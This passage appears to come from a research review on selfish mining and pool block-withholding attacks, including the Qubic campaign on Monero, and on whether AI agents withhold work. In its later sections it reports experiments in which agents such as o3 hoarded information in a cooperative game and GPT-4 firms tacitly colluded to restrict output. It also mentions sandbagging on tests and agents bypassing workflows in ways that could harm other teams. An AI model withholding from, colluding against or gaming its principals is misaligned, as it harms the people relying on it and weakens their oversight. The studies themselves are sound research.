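Strategic miners can also attack one another's pools through block withholding. A pool cannot watch its members' machines, so it pays them by the number of partial solutions they send. These meet a much easier target than the network's. An attacker sends the partial solutions and collects its pay, but throws away any full solution. It cannot use the full solution itself, because the block already contains the pool's payment address.

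A miner who joins a pool with all its machines and withholds the blocks they find earns less than it would by mining alone. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) showed that a pool can profit by sending only some of its miners to infiltrate another pool this way. If two pools each have 25% of the network's power, the paper's equations imply that the attacker does best to use about a sixth of its machines as infiltrators. These earn about 10% less than before, because the victim's income is now split among more members. But because the infiltrators contribute no blocks, the network's difficulty falls, and the attacker's other machines earn about 4% more. Overall, the attacker gains 1.9%. In this model the gain arrives only after the difficulty adjusts, a delay that the version studied by Doger and Ulukus often avoids.

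The victim can retaliate with the same attack. The table shows each pool's income per unit of mining power, with Pool A's listed first in each pair. A pool earns 1 if neither attacks.

| | Pool B does not attack | Pool B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool A does not attack | 1, 1 | 0.899, 1.019 |
| Pool A attacks | 1.019, 0.899 | 0.919, 0.919 |

Each pool earns more by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both lose about 8%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties' individually best choices leave both worse off. Miners outside the two pools gain about 8%, because mining difficulty falls and nobody infiltrates them.

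Eyal found the same pattern for any number of equally large pools. When two pools attack each other, a pool comes out ahead only if it has more than half of the network's power. Mutual withholding lets two selfish miners with 24% of the power each gain at the expense of honest miners, but it makes two pools that infiltrate each other lose to everyone else.

Pools play this game every day, so they could keep a truce by threatening to retaliate. Eyal noted in 2014 that pools rarely reported such attacks, and inferred that they might have reached an explicit or unspoken agreement. He considered the truce fragile because a pool can detect an attack without being able to identify the attacker. The pool can see that it is receiving too few full solutions relative to partial ones. But if the attacker divides its machines among many small accounts, each of which would normally find a full solution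 about once a year, no single account looks suspicious. *SquirRL* cites a 2019 report in which the founder of F2Pool, a mining pool, condemned Chinese pools for attacking competitors in this way.

Eyal expected that constant attacks would drive miners out of open pools and into smaller private ones whose members trust one another. He thought this might be good for Bitcoin, since it would spread mining power more widely.

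*SquirRL* also trained two learning programs on this game. Each represented a pool and chose how much of its power to send into the other. After a million rounds, their choices and incomes were within 0.01 of the equilibrium in which both attack. Each program had learned to increase its own income, but together they reached an outcome that was worse than a truce for pools without a majority. The result leaves open whether such programs could keep a truce, because each round was a separate game and neither program could base its choice on what the other had done before.

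### When blocks differ in value

Most of these models treat every block as equally valuable, but transaction fees vary. In August 2024, the launch of Babylon, a service that let users lock up bitcoins, set off a rush to get transactions into the chain. Fees rose from 0.14 bitcoins in one block to 9.52 in the next. For seven blocks, the fixed reward of 3.125 bitcoins per block was about a quarter of what miners earned.

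Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards*, calculated how such income affects a lone withholder. They combined the fixed reward with fees that build up over time and an occasional random bonus. They measured income per unit of time and explicitly included the difficulty adjustment, because fees depend on the time between blocks. Their miner hides a new block only if it is worth less than a set cutoff, and publishes a more valuable one at once rather than risk losing it in a tie.

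If no honest miners build on the withholder's block in a tie, counting all three kinds of income means the cutoff strategy becomes profitable with about 22% less mining power. That would lower the usual threshold from one third of the mining power to about 26%. A miner that pursues the random bonuses can profit with less than 10%. However, a miner that counts both fees and block rewards hides blocks less often than one that counts only fees.

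The share of mining power above which withholding pays therefore depends on what miners earn from a block and on what other miners do. It is unclear how these two factors combine, because Bahrani and colleagues study only one withholder and Perešíni and colleagues leave out fees.

Learning programs also respond to additional rewards. Bahrani and colleagues cite Zur and colleagues (2023), who used reinforcement learning to find withholding strategies that could be profitable with less mining power when some transactions carry very large fees. *SquirRL* tested a simplified version of a voting scheme then planned for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. Participants would vote on which blocks to make permanent, and those who backed a losing block would pay a penalty. An earlier analysis had found honest voting to be an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes, but it considered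 only voting.

A program that could both mine and vote learned to hide a branch while honest participants voted for the public block. It then released the branch, which drew the remaining votes, and the early voters incurred the penalty. With this strategy, the program earned up to 30% more in voting rewards than it would have by voting honestly.

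## Has selfish mining worked on a live chain?

The results so far come from calculations and simulations. The best-documented attempt at selfish mining on a live chain was on Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Between August and October 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic directed its mining pool at Monero and advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* and found that Qubic never held a lasting majority and earned less than it would have from honest mining.

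### How Qubic attracted miners

Eyal and Sirer expected a selfish pool to grow because withholding would let it pay its members more. Qubic instead attracted miners with a subsidy. It sold the Monero coins it mined and used the money to pay miners bonuses and to buy and destroy its own token, QUBIC, making the remaining tokens scarcer.

In late July, The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reported that the bonuses had lifted Qubic above 27% of Monero's mining power. Estimates of its July peak vary. DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic's thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* puts it at up to 40% and reports that miners then boycotted the pool. A later DL News article says Qubic's share rose from 2% in May to a peak of about 45%, then fell to about 10% after the boycott.

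On 12 August, Qubic announced that it had reached 51% and had reorganised the chain by releasing a branch that replaced blocks the network had already accepted. Analysts at BitMEX Research doubt that Qubic had a majority and note that the reorganisation covered only six blocks, according to The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role*. Ricardo Spagni, a Monero contributor, argued that a pool with a real majority would have kept going, collected the rewards and driven other miners out.

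The Qubic community then hired one of its harshest critics to check the claim. *The Qubic Minority Report*, which draws on access to Qubic's wallet, shows that Qubic found 250 of the 699 blocks (36%) added to the chain in the 24 hours up to midday on 12 August. That share overstates Qubic's mining power if it was orphaning other miners' blocks. The report concludes that Qubic had at least 28% of the power and that a majority was implausible.

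Qubic's claim may have rested on a very short period. According to ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*, Qubic reported mining 80% of blocks over two hours. Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour, so luck has a large effect on a miner's share over such a short time. A miner with a steady 35% of the mining power would find at least half of an hour's blocks about once every 15 hours.

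### Counting Qubic's blocks

Monero's privacy makes such claims hard to check. Blocks do not record which pool found them, and each reward goes to a one-time address that outsiders cannot link to its owner. Lee and Kim therefore combined several sources. They collected blocks, including orphans, from their own Monero node and from public ones. In the last three weeks of the campaign, they also polled Qubic's pool every five seconds to see which block its miners were building on. Two members of the Monero community, Sergei Chernykh and a user called DataHoarder, supplied blocks they had gathered by monitoring Qubic's network. After each week ended, Qubic published its view keys, which reveal the payments an address has received.

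Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks by a pattern in a data field that miners fill in themselves. Of the 13,000 blocks that matched, 12,989 also appeared in the community's collection. After merging the sources, they attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.38%) to Qubic and used this share to estimate α, Qubic's mining power. The count includes orphaned blocks because withholding affects which blocks survive but not how many a miner finds. Qubic's share approached or passed half in a few individual hours, but it did not reach 51% on any day or in any week.

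The researchers could not see directly when Qubic was withholding blocks, so they searched for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour, and joined stretches separated by short gaps. They found ten suspected withholding periods, totalling 430 hours, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.33%. When Qubic's blocks competed with others at the same height, their timestamps were mostly earlier than the others' or about the same, which is the pattern a pool would leave if it found blocks and held them back.

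The campaign also produced deeper forks. Orphaned branches longer than one block became common during the periods of high Qubic activity but were rare outside them. ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* reports that a hidden branch released on 14 September replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions. ForkLog and many in the community attributed the branch to Qubic, but Oramas (2025) notes in *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* that nobody had officially confirmed this.

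### Prediction and outcome

Lee and Kim estimated γ, the tie-breaking share, by looking at ties between one Qubic block and one block from another miner and checking which the next honest miner built on. Their weekly estimates were close to zero, far below the γ close to 1 that Eyal and Sirer had feared. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing blocks, even though Qubic had usually found them earlier.

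The formula for selfish mining predicts that a pool with 28.33% of the power and γ = 0 will get 24.56% of the blocks in the chain. Qubic got 25.75%. The model correctly predicted that Qubic would lose by withholding, since it had less than the one third it needed to profit, but slightly overestimated the loss. One reason is that in eight of the ten periods, Qubic won more ties than its average power would suggest. Its power may have been above average at those moments.

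Individual periods differ widely from these averages. In five of the periods Qubic had more than a third of the power, so the formula predicts a gain even with γ = 0. The table applies the formula to each of these periods.

| Suspected withholding period | Blocks added to the chain | Qubic's power (α) | Predicted share of the chain | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 508 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
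| 2 | 132 | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 326 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 507 | 33.7% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 617 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% |

Qubic came out ahead in periods 1 and 3, roughly broke even in periods 4 and 9, and did very badly in period 2. Each period lasted less than a day, so luck accounts for some of the variation. Still, a pool that only occasionally had more than a third of the mining power could not rely on the long-run gains the formula predicts.

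Selfish mining is supposed to become profitable later, when the difficulty falls. Monero frequently recalculates its difficulty from a moving window of recent blocks, so Qubic did not have to wait two weeks as it would have on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimated what the difficulty would have been if blocks had kept arriving at the normal rate during the withholding periods. They estimate that the lower difficulty brought Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps that followed, an increase of 6.3%.

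Qubic still earned only 11,045 block rewards over the ten periods and the gaps after them, while honest mining with the same power would have earned about 11,505. The shortfall is 4.0%, and it would have been about twice as large without the fall in difficulty. The result does not depend much on how the researchers defined the withholding periods. In all 80 combinations of settings they tried, Qubic earned less during the periods than its share of the power would have brought.

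### What the mining model left out

Part of the loss came from mistakes that a model of rational miners does not include. Lee and Kim confirmed 11 cases in which Qubic competed with itself by mining two blocks that followed the same earlier block. Nine occurred between 14 and 17 August, and six fell within about 95 minutes in period 2. In the same period, Qubic lost all 14 of its ties with other miners. It had 38% of the mining power, so the chance of losing them all through bad luck alone was about 0.1%. Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic was failing to coordinate the tasks it sent to its miners.

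Qubic also changed its strategy. In period 8, by far the longest, it often published its secret branch while two blocks ahead, rather than waiting until its lead had shrunk to one, as in Eyal and Sirer's rule. Publishing earlier is safer but less profitable in theory. At Qubic's average power, Lee and Kim's model of this cautious rule predicts that Qubic would get 23.71% of the chain.

Qubic had difficulty keeping blocks secret because it had to send its miners instructions, which Monero volunteers recorded by connecting to its network from several places. When the volunteers had enough information to rebuild a hidden block, they tried to send it to Monero's nodes before Qubic released it. Eyal and Sirer had foreseen that an infiltrator could expose a selfish pool this way. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages, changing their routes and withholding part of each block's contents until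 publication. The volunteers could then identify most blocks only after Qubic published them.

It is unclear whether the volunteers reduced Qubic's income, and Lee and Kim could not measure the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' model, pools that detect a hidden block automatically work against it. Monero's software had no rule for how nodes should react to an exposed block, so although people detected many hidden blocks, they had no reliable way to act on the information. The monitoring did have a drawback for Qubic, whose network appeared to become more centralised as it tried to keep the volunteers out. It also complicates the study, because some of the release patterns may reflect a reaction to being watched rather than a plan for earning more.

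Exchanges are also outside the mining model, and several responded in August by suspending Monero withdrawals. Kraken stopped accepting deposits. According to Mugglehead's *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat*, it later resumed them but waited for 720 blocks before crediting an account, which takes a day at Monero's usual pace. Users faced these restrictions even though BitMEX Research had found no evidence that anyone had spent coins twice.

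The largest omission is Qubic's income from outside Monero. According to ChainCatcher's summary of Qubic's own account, the pool mined about 750 Monero coins, then worth roughly $190,000, in the round that included the "51%" claim. It paid its miners and network operators about $200,000 in QUBIC. Their earnings therefore depended heavily on the price of QUBIC, and only indirectly on how many of the pool's Monero blocks stayed on the chain.

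The attention cost Qubic little in block rewards. Monero pays 0.6 coins per block, so the 460 missing blocks were worth about $80,000 at mid-October prices, not counting whatever Qubic spent on attracting miners. Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, calls the campaign "a costly advertising gimmick", and Lee and Kim also consider publicity a possible motive. A model that counts only block rewards would correctly show that a pool of Qubic's size earns more by not withholding, but would wrongly predict that Qubic wouldn't withhold. An analysis of AI agents could make the same mistake if it counted only the reward their designers had in mind.

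### What the prices show

A Goldfinger attack profits from damaging the target currency, so it should lower that currency's price. The Defiant reported that Monero fell by about 11% and QUBIC rose by nearly 30% in the week of the "51%" claim. But Lee and Kim found that over the whole campaign, from 1 August to 17 October, Monero lost 1.0% and QUBIC lost 43.2%. Monero even rose by 7.4% in the hours after the 18-block reorganisation.

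So the direction of the effect depends on the dates chosen. Prices also cannot show what would have happened without the campaign, because cryptocurrencies often rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to it. They don't show who bought or sold, either. Someone who sold QUBIC in mid-August could have made money from a campaign that left long-term holders poorer.

Qubic's public statements do not fit a Goldfinger attack well. The project said it had held back from taking full control partly because of internal discussions about whether this would hurt Monero's price. That concern makes sense for a pool that was selling Monero to pay its miners. The developer Peter Todd suggested that Qubic instead aimed to cut other miners' income until they joined it or gave up.

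If that was the aim, it had no lasting success. In April 2026, MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* reported that Qubic had finished moving its mining from Monero to Dogecoin, another cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) shows that Monero's total mining power in late October 2026 was close to its peak for the year.

### Searching other chains

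Qubic announced what it was doing, but a miner interested only in profit would keep quiet, so researchers have looked for traces of selfish mining in the chains. As early as January 2014, ScienceBlogs' *Is Bitcoin Currently Experiencing a Selfish Miner Attack?* examined Bitcoin data and concluded "Probably not."

Li, Campajola and Tessone (2022), in *Twisted by the Pools*, ran a much larger search, covering five cryptocurrencies from their launch to the end of 2020. Their test relies on the fact that in honest mining, finding one block does not make a miner more likely to find the next. A selfish miner often releases several blocks together, so its blocks should follow one another more often than chance would predict. In a run of 5,000 blocks, for example, an honest miner with 30% of the mining power should have about 450 pairs of consecutive blocks, and more than 491 would count as suspicious.

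The test found little abnormal mining on Bitcoin or Litecoin, more on Ethereum, and most on Bitcoin Cash and Monacoin, a small Japanese currency. On Monacoin, about half of all miners looked abnormal in every period they were active. The number of abnormal miners peaked in June and July 2018, shortly after a reported selfish mining attack on Monacoin in May that caused about $90,000 in damage. That figure measures other people's losses, so it does not show whether the attacker earned more block rewards than honest mining would have brought.

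It is hard to believe that half of Monacoin's miners were mining selfishly, since most would have been far too small to profit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern. For instance, a miner learns of its own block before anyone else and so gets a head start on the next one.

The test also assumes that each miner's power stays constant within a period, which was five days for Monacoin. An honest miner with 20% of the power for one day and none for the other four has an average share of 4%, but it mines two blocks in a row five times as often as the test expects of a miner with a steady 4%. Miners who move between currencies could therefore look selfish, especially on small chains. The results justify a closer look at particular miners, but they do not measure how common selfish mining is.

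A test that finds no sign of selfish mining is also inconclusive. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023) describes a strategy that is profitable for a miner with 38.2% of the mining power and produces the same pattern of orphans as honest mining on a slightly slower network. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) points out that no test that looks only at the pattern of blocks can detect this strategy.

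Better records of discarded blocks could still help detect cruder strategies. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) presents a tool that recovers discarded Bitcoin blocks from the records of other chains. Some miners submit the same work to Bitcoin and to a second chain, which may keep a trace of a block that Bitcoin rejected. The tool found a very high number of discarded blocks from Foundry, a large Bitcoin pool, on 11 and 12 September 2025. Its developer had not yet investigated the cause. These losses are not good evidence of selfish mining, because a pool with a slow connection would also lose blocks, and a successful selfish miner would mostly make others lose theirs.

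### Why are there so few known cases?

Doger and Ulukus report that many researchers blame the delay before selfish mining pays, during which the attacker's share of mining power could fall or others could respond. The Monero campaign suggests that the delay is not the whole explanation, because Qubic faced a much shorter delay and still lost money on block rewards. If γ is usually near zero, as it was in that campaign, a pool needs more than a third of the mining power to profit from selfish mining, and few pools are that large.

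Another explanation is that miners avoid anything that could lower the value of their coins and machines. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are of little use for anything else, so a loss of confidence in Bitcoin would hurt them for years. Monero favours ordinary processors, which can switch to other work. Zawy and *The Qubic Minority Report* argue that this left Monero exposed, because Qubic could attract machines whose owners had little stake in Monero's future. Someone replying to Zawy objected that specialised chips create a different weakness, since governments could seize control of the few factories that make them.

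The price of Monero gives this explanation only limited support. It was almost unchanged after months of disruption, so the threat of a price collapse may be weaker than miners assume. But Monero could be a special case, because its users have fewer alternatives than Bitcoin's. In *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate*, a press release that The Defiant carried, Qubic's founder predicted that the price would hold because people who value anonymity had nowhere else to go.

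Block withholding inside a pool does not always involve a delay, and it can be hard to trace. If delay and the risk of being traced are what hold selfish mining back, attacks on pools should be easier to find. Doger and Ulukus cite one example, the Bitcoin pool Eligius, which announced in 2014 that a member's withholding had cost it 300 bitcoins.

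## Do AI agents withhold work or information, and does it pay them?

A selfish miner withholds blocks because, with enough mining power, it earns more that way. Researchers have seen AI agents hold back information or output in games where this earned them nothing, in games where helping would have cost them something, and in simulated markets where producing less raised their profits. An analysis of incentives can explain the behaviour only if the agent has something to gain. (Language models may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, but any gain then depends on how people react to the score, not on other agents losing work.)

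### When sharing is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work in a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different share of 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds each piece.

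Sending a piece to another agent neither raises nor lowers the sender's own revenue, because the sender keeps a copy and a finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks per run, which Yadav and colleagues took as the maximum.

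They tested eight models from 2025, with five runs each, and added two versions of the game to find out why some groups did badly. In one, software sent all the requests, and the agents still had to decide whether to share. In the other, software answered all the requests, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives the tasks finished as a percentage of the maximum.

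| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

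More capable models did not generally do better, and o3 finished only a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. When requests were answered automatically, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all came close to the maximum, so they could ask for pieces and submit tasks. All three stayed below 20% when the requests were automated instead. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models failed mainly because they withheld information.

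The evidence for this is weakest for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but only 77% when software made the requests for them, which should have helped. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%. An agent that fails to submit its own completed task isn't withholding anything from the others. The automatic requests may have swamped the agents with messages.

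The evidence against o3 is stronger because its agents wrote about withholding. The prompt asked every agent to record "private thoughts" along with its actions, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may be justifications for a choice rather than its cause. But the notes are consistent with o3's behavior, since it answered only 60% of requests.

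Bargaining might make some sense if the other agents share only in return for something, because an agent that gives everything away has nothing left to trade. The study does not measure whether the agents that withheld most finished more tasks than the rest of their group. Withholding hurt the groups as a whole. Ten o3 agents finished 34 tasks in total, compared with 161 for ten Gemini 2.5 Pro agents.

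### Three attempts to make agents share

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the game. The first explicitly told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini went from 79 tasks to 157, and o3 from 34 to 63. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. This raised o3 to 100 tasks and GPT-5-mini to 137. The third hid the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini went from 12 tasks to 25, and GPT-5-mini improved by 49%. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 15% fewer tasks, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

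Yadav and colleagues interpret the results as showing that instructions help models that lack skill, while payment helps models that are unwilling to share. The results only partly support this, because GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues class as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the payment. The instructions address unwillingness as well as lack of skill, because they also tell agents to send what others request.

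With the payment, o3's agents answered 69% of requests instead of 60%, and they submitted 77% of the tasks they could complete instead of 45%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from agents submitting tasks for which they already had the pieces.

### Inability, framing or training?

Several studies suggest that agents often fail to cooperate because they are bad at it. *The Collaboration Gap* had 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs, and many that did well alone did much worse with a partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* found that leading models fail at even simple coordination problems, partly because they reason poorly about what their partner will do. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), each team member held part of the evidence for a prediction. Even when the messages contained enough information, agents sometimes failed to pick out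 the relevant part or use it correctly.

How a prompt presents the situation also matters. Yadav and colleagues' prompt includes a table of every agent's revenue, which could make a cooperative task look like a contest. Hiding the table helped most models, but the same change removed other things from the prompt, so the improvement may not be due to the table alone. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. When the researchers told agents which model family each of the others belonged to, the group split into factions that preferred their own label. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled or invented them, and disappeared when the labels were removed.

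The length of the history in a prompt can have a similar effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had models play a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, but only 25% of the time when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models almost always cooperated, however much history they saw.

Such differences between models probably come from training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The six Anthropic models cooperated between 39% and 72% of the time, with the larger models at the upper end. The OpenAI models ranged from 1.5% to 54%, and newer generations cooperated less. GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini.

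The most plausible explanation for o3's results in the free-sharing game is that training left it unusually ready to treat a shared task as a negotiation, and features of the prompt may have encouraged this. Inability does not explain the results, because o3 did almost perfectly when it no longer had to answer requests. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same prompt and shared freely. Difficulty handling many messages fits better for o3-mini, which hardly ever wrote about withholding.

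Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and some evidence suggests that newer models have the opposite fault. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested pairs of agents, including some running on GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Each agent received only its own score, but the agents still did each other favours that bypassed the intended workflow and could harm other teams. Gemini-3.7-Flash did the favour 87.5% of the time and refused 2.5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna did it 56% of the time and refused 7.5% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases it did nothing.

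### When helping has a price

Checking a colleague's work takes time and computation, and most of the benefit goes to the colleague. Economists call this problem moral hazard when others also cannot see how much effort the checker makes. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this problem into a game for AI agents.

In the two-agent version, each agent chooses from a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Before choosing, each agent either answers an unrelated question for a reward of its own or pays to inspect its partner's list. An agent that inspects can then post a warning on an anonymous board.

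Each agent earns 0.35 points for answering its own question correctly, 0.15 for a correct final choice, and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. An agent loses 0.10 for inspecting. If both agents inspect, post warnings and heed them, each gets 0.55. If both answer their own questions instead, each gets 0.35, because the unsafe option has the highest visible value and an agent without a warning tends to pick it.

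GPT-5.6 Sol inspected every time, and its pairs always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected 90% of the time, and its pairs succeeded in 78% of games. Muse Spark 1.1 inspected about half the time, and its pairs succeeded in 22% of games. Claude Fable 5 inspected 27% of the time, and its pairs never succeeded. Pairs of eight of the 14 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also never succeeded, though some failed for reasons other than preferring their own reward. Mistral NeMo 12B, for example, replied in a valid format only 7% of the time.

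Malenfant next varied the cost of inspecting. A pair does better if both agents inspect than if neither does, as long as the cost is below 0.30. But above 0.15, an agent whose partner inspects can gain by answering its own question instead. Sol inspected 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Opus inspected 100% of the time at no cost, 46% at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40. Both models shifted away from inspecting at around 0.30, where it stopped benefiting the pair, well above the 0.15 at which one agent could gain by skipping it.

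In another experiment, software played the partner, and Malenfant varied the agent's share of the team's reward, which was worth one point in total. An agent that inspected lost 0.35 points from its own question, plus a deduction for the inspection itself. With a deduction of 0.10 points, the total loss was 0.45 points, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff should inspect only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward.

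Sol followed this rule almost exactly across nine costs. It never inspected when its share was just below the threshold and always did when its share was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved nearly the same way. But Fable 5 inspected in 98% of the decisions where inspecting lowered its payoff, and Opus did so in 46%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misunderstood the game. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

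Fable 5 looks selfish in the full game but generous in the simpler one. Formatting errors may explain part of the difference, since only 49% of its replies in the full game had a valid format. A low rate of helping is therefore poor evidence of a selfish motive unless the experiment also shows that the agent was able to help.

An agent can also stop gathering information for others without leaving them worse off. Malenfant automatically rewrote the agents' prompts to raise their scores. Muse Spark 1.1 then succeeded in every game but almost stopped inspecting, because its new prompts contained the rule that the option with the highest visible value is the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the game so that the lowest-valued option was unsafe, Muse's success rate dropped to zero. A method that gave credit for an inspection only if it improved the result led Muse to inspect every time, and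 its pairs then succeeded even after such changes.

Other experiments confirm that models respond very differently to a temptation to hold back. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. With no manager and no communication, Claude agents always cooperated and gave half their tokens on average. Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time, and Qwen agents gave nothing.

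### When producing less raises profits

In a Cournot market, a standard model in economics, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms' output in a Nash equilibrium, the Nash level, is higher than the output that would maximize their combined profit.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for such a market. The product's price is 100 minus half the total output. Suppose two firms can each make it for 40 per unit. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 40 units and earns 800. If both cut their output to 30, the price rises from 60 to 70 and each earns 900. But if only one firm cuts its output, it earns 750 and its rival earns 1,000, so each firm does best when only the other cuts.

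In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, manage firms in this kind of market. The agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They saw the results of earlier rounds but did not know who their competitors were and could not talk to them. GPT-4 settled at the Nash level against a program that always produced the Nash amount, and also against one that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round.

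When two GPT-4 agents faced each other over nine runs of 300 rounds, however, they often produced well below the Nash level, in some cases only half of it. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price, and profits were usually higher too, though not always equally shared.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. The agents' investment decisions were close to optimal, which makes general incompetence unlikely. If the firms had chosen their best responses to each other from any point in the runs, output would have returned to the Nash level in about three rounds. These checks show that a firm could have earned more in the short run by producing more, but not that the agents knew this or feared retaliation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Abada and Lambin suggesting that learning programs can appear to collude only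 because they have not explored enough alternatives.

Results from a market with five firms of unequal size give some support to the idea of deliberate restriction. The four largest firms produced less than the Nash amount, and prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash amount and earned more than twice its Nash profit. The same model thus restricted output when doing so had a large effect on the price, and otherwise took advantage of the other firms' restraint. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with programs that always chose the best response, prices returned almost to the Nash level.

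### Rules, fines and larger markets

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop agents from dividing a market between them. Two firms sold two products, and each firm could make one more cheaply than the other. The prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times, pairing GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model or a different one.

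The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, but nobody enforced this. In the third, a program monitored each firm's output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The researchers rated each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and dominated a product than they would at the Nash level.

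| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe market division (4) | Average total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with it than without it. Enforcement, which involved 427 fines and 12 suspensions, reduced market division in every pairing. The fines caused part of the drop in profits, so the drop does not measure how much the firms had gained by colluding.

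To deter violations, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the example above, each firm earns an extra 100 when both hold back, so if the monitor catches one violation in five, the penalty has to be at least 500.

However, the ratings measure market division, not whether the firms produced less in total. Firms with different costs have good reason to specialise somewhat, so the researchers compared their specialisation with the Nash level. The researchers modelled their market on an earlier study, in which agents divided the products among themselves but often produced more than a monopolist would. Deshpande and Jacobson's experiment is therefore better evidence that agents restrict output, while this one shows that a ban in a prompt may not change how agents pursue profit.

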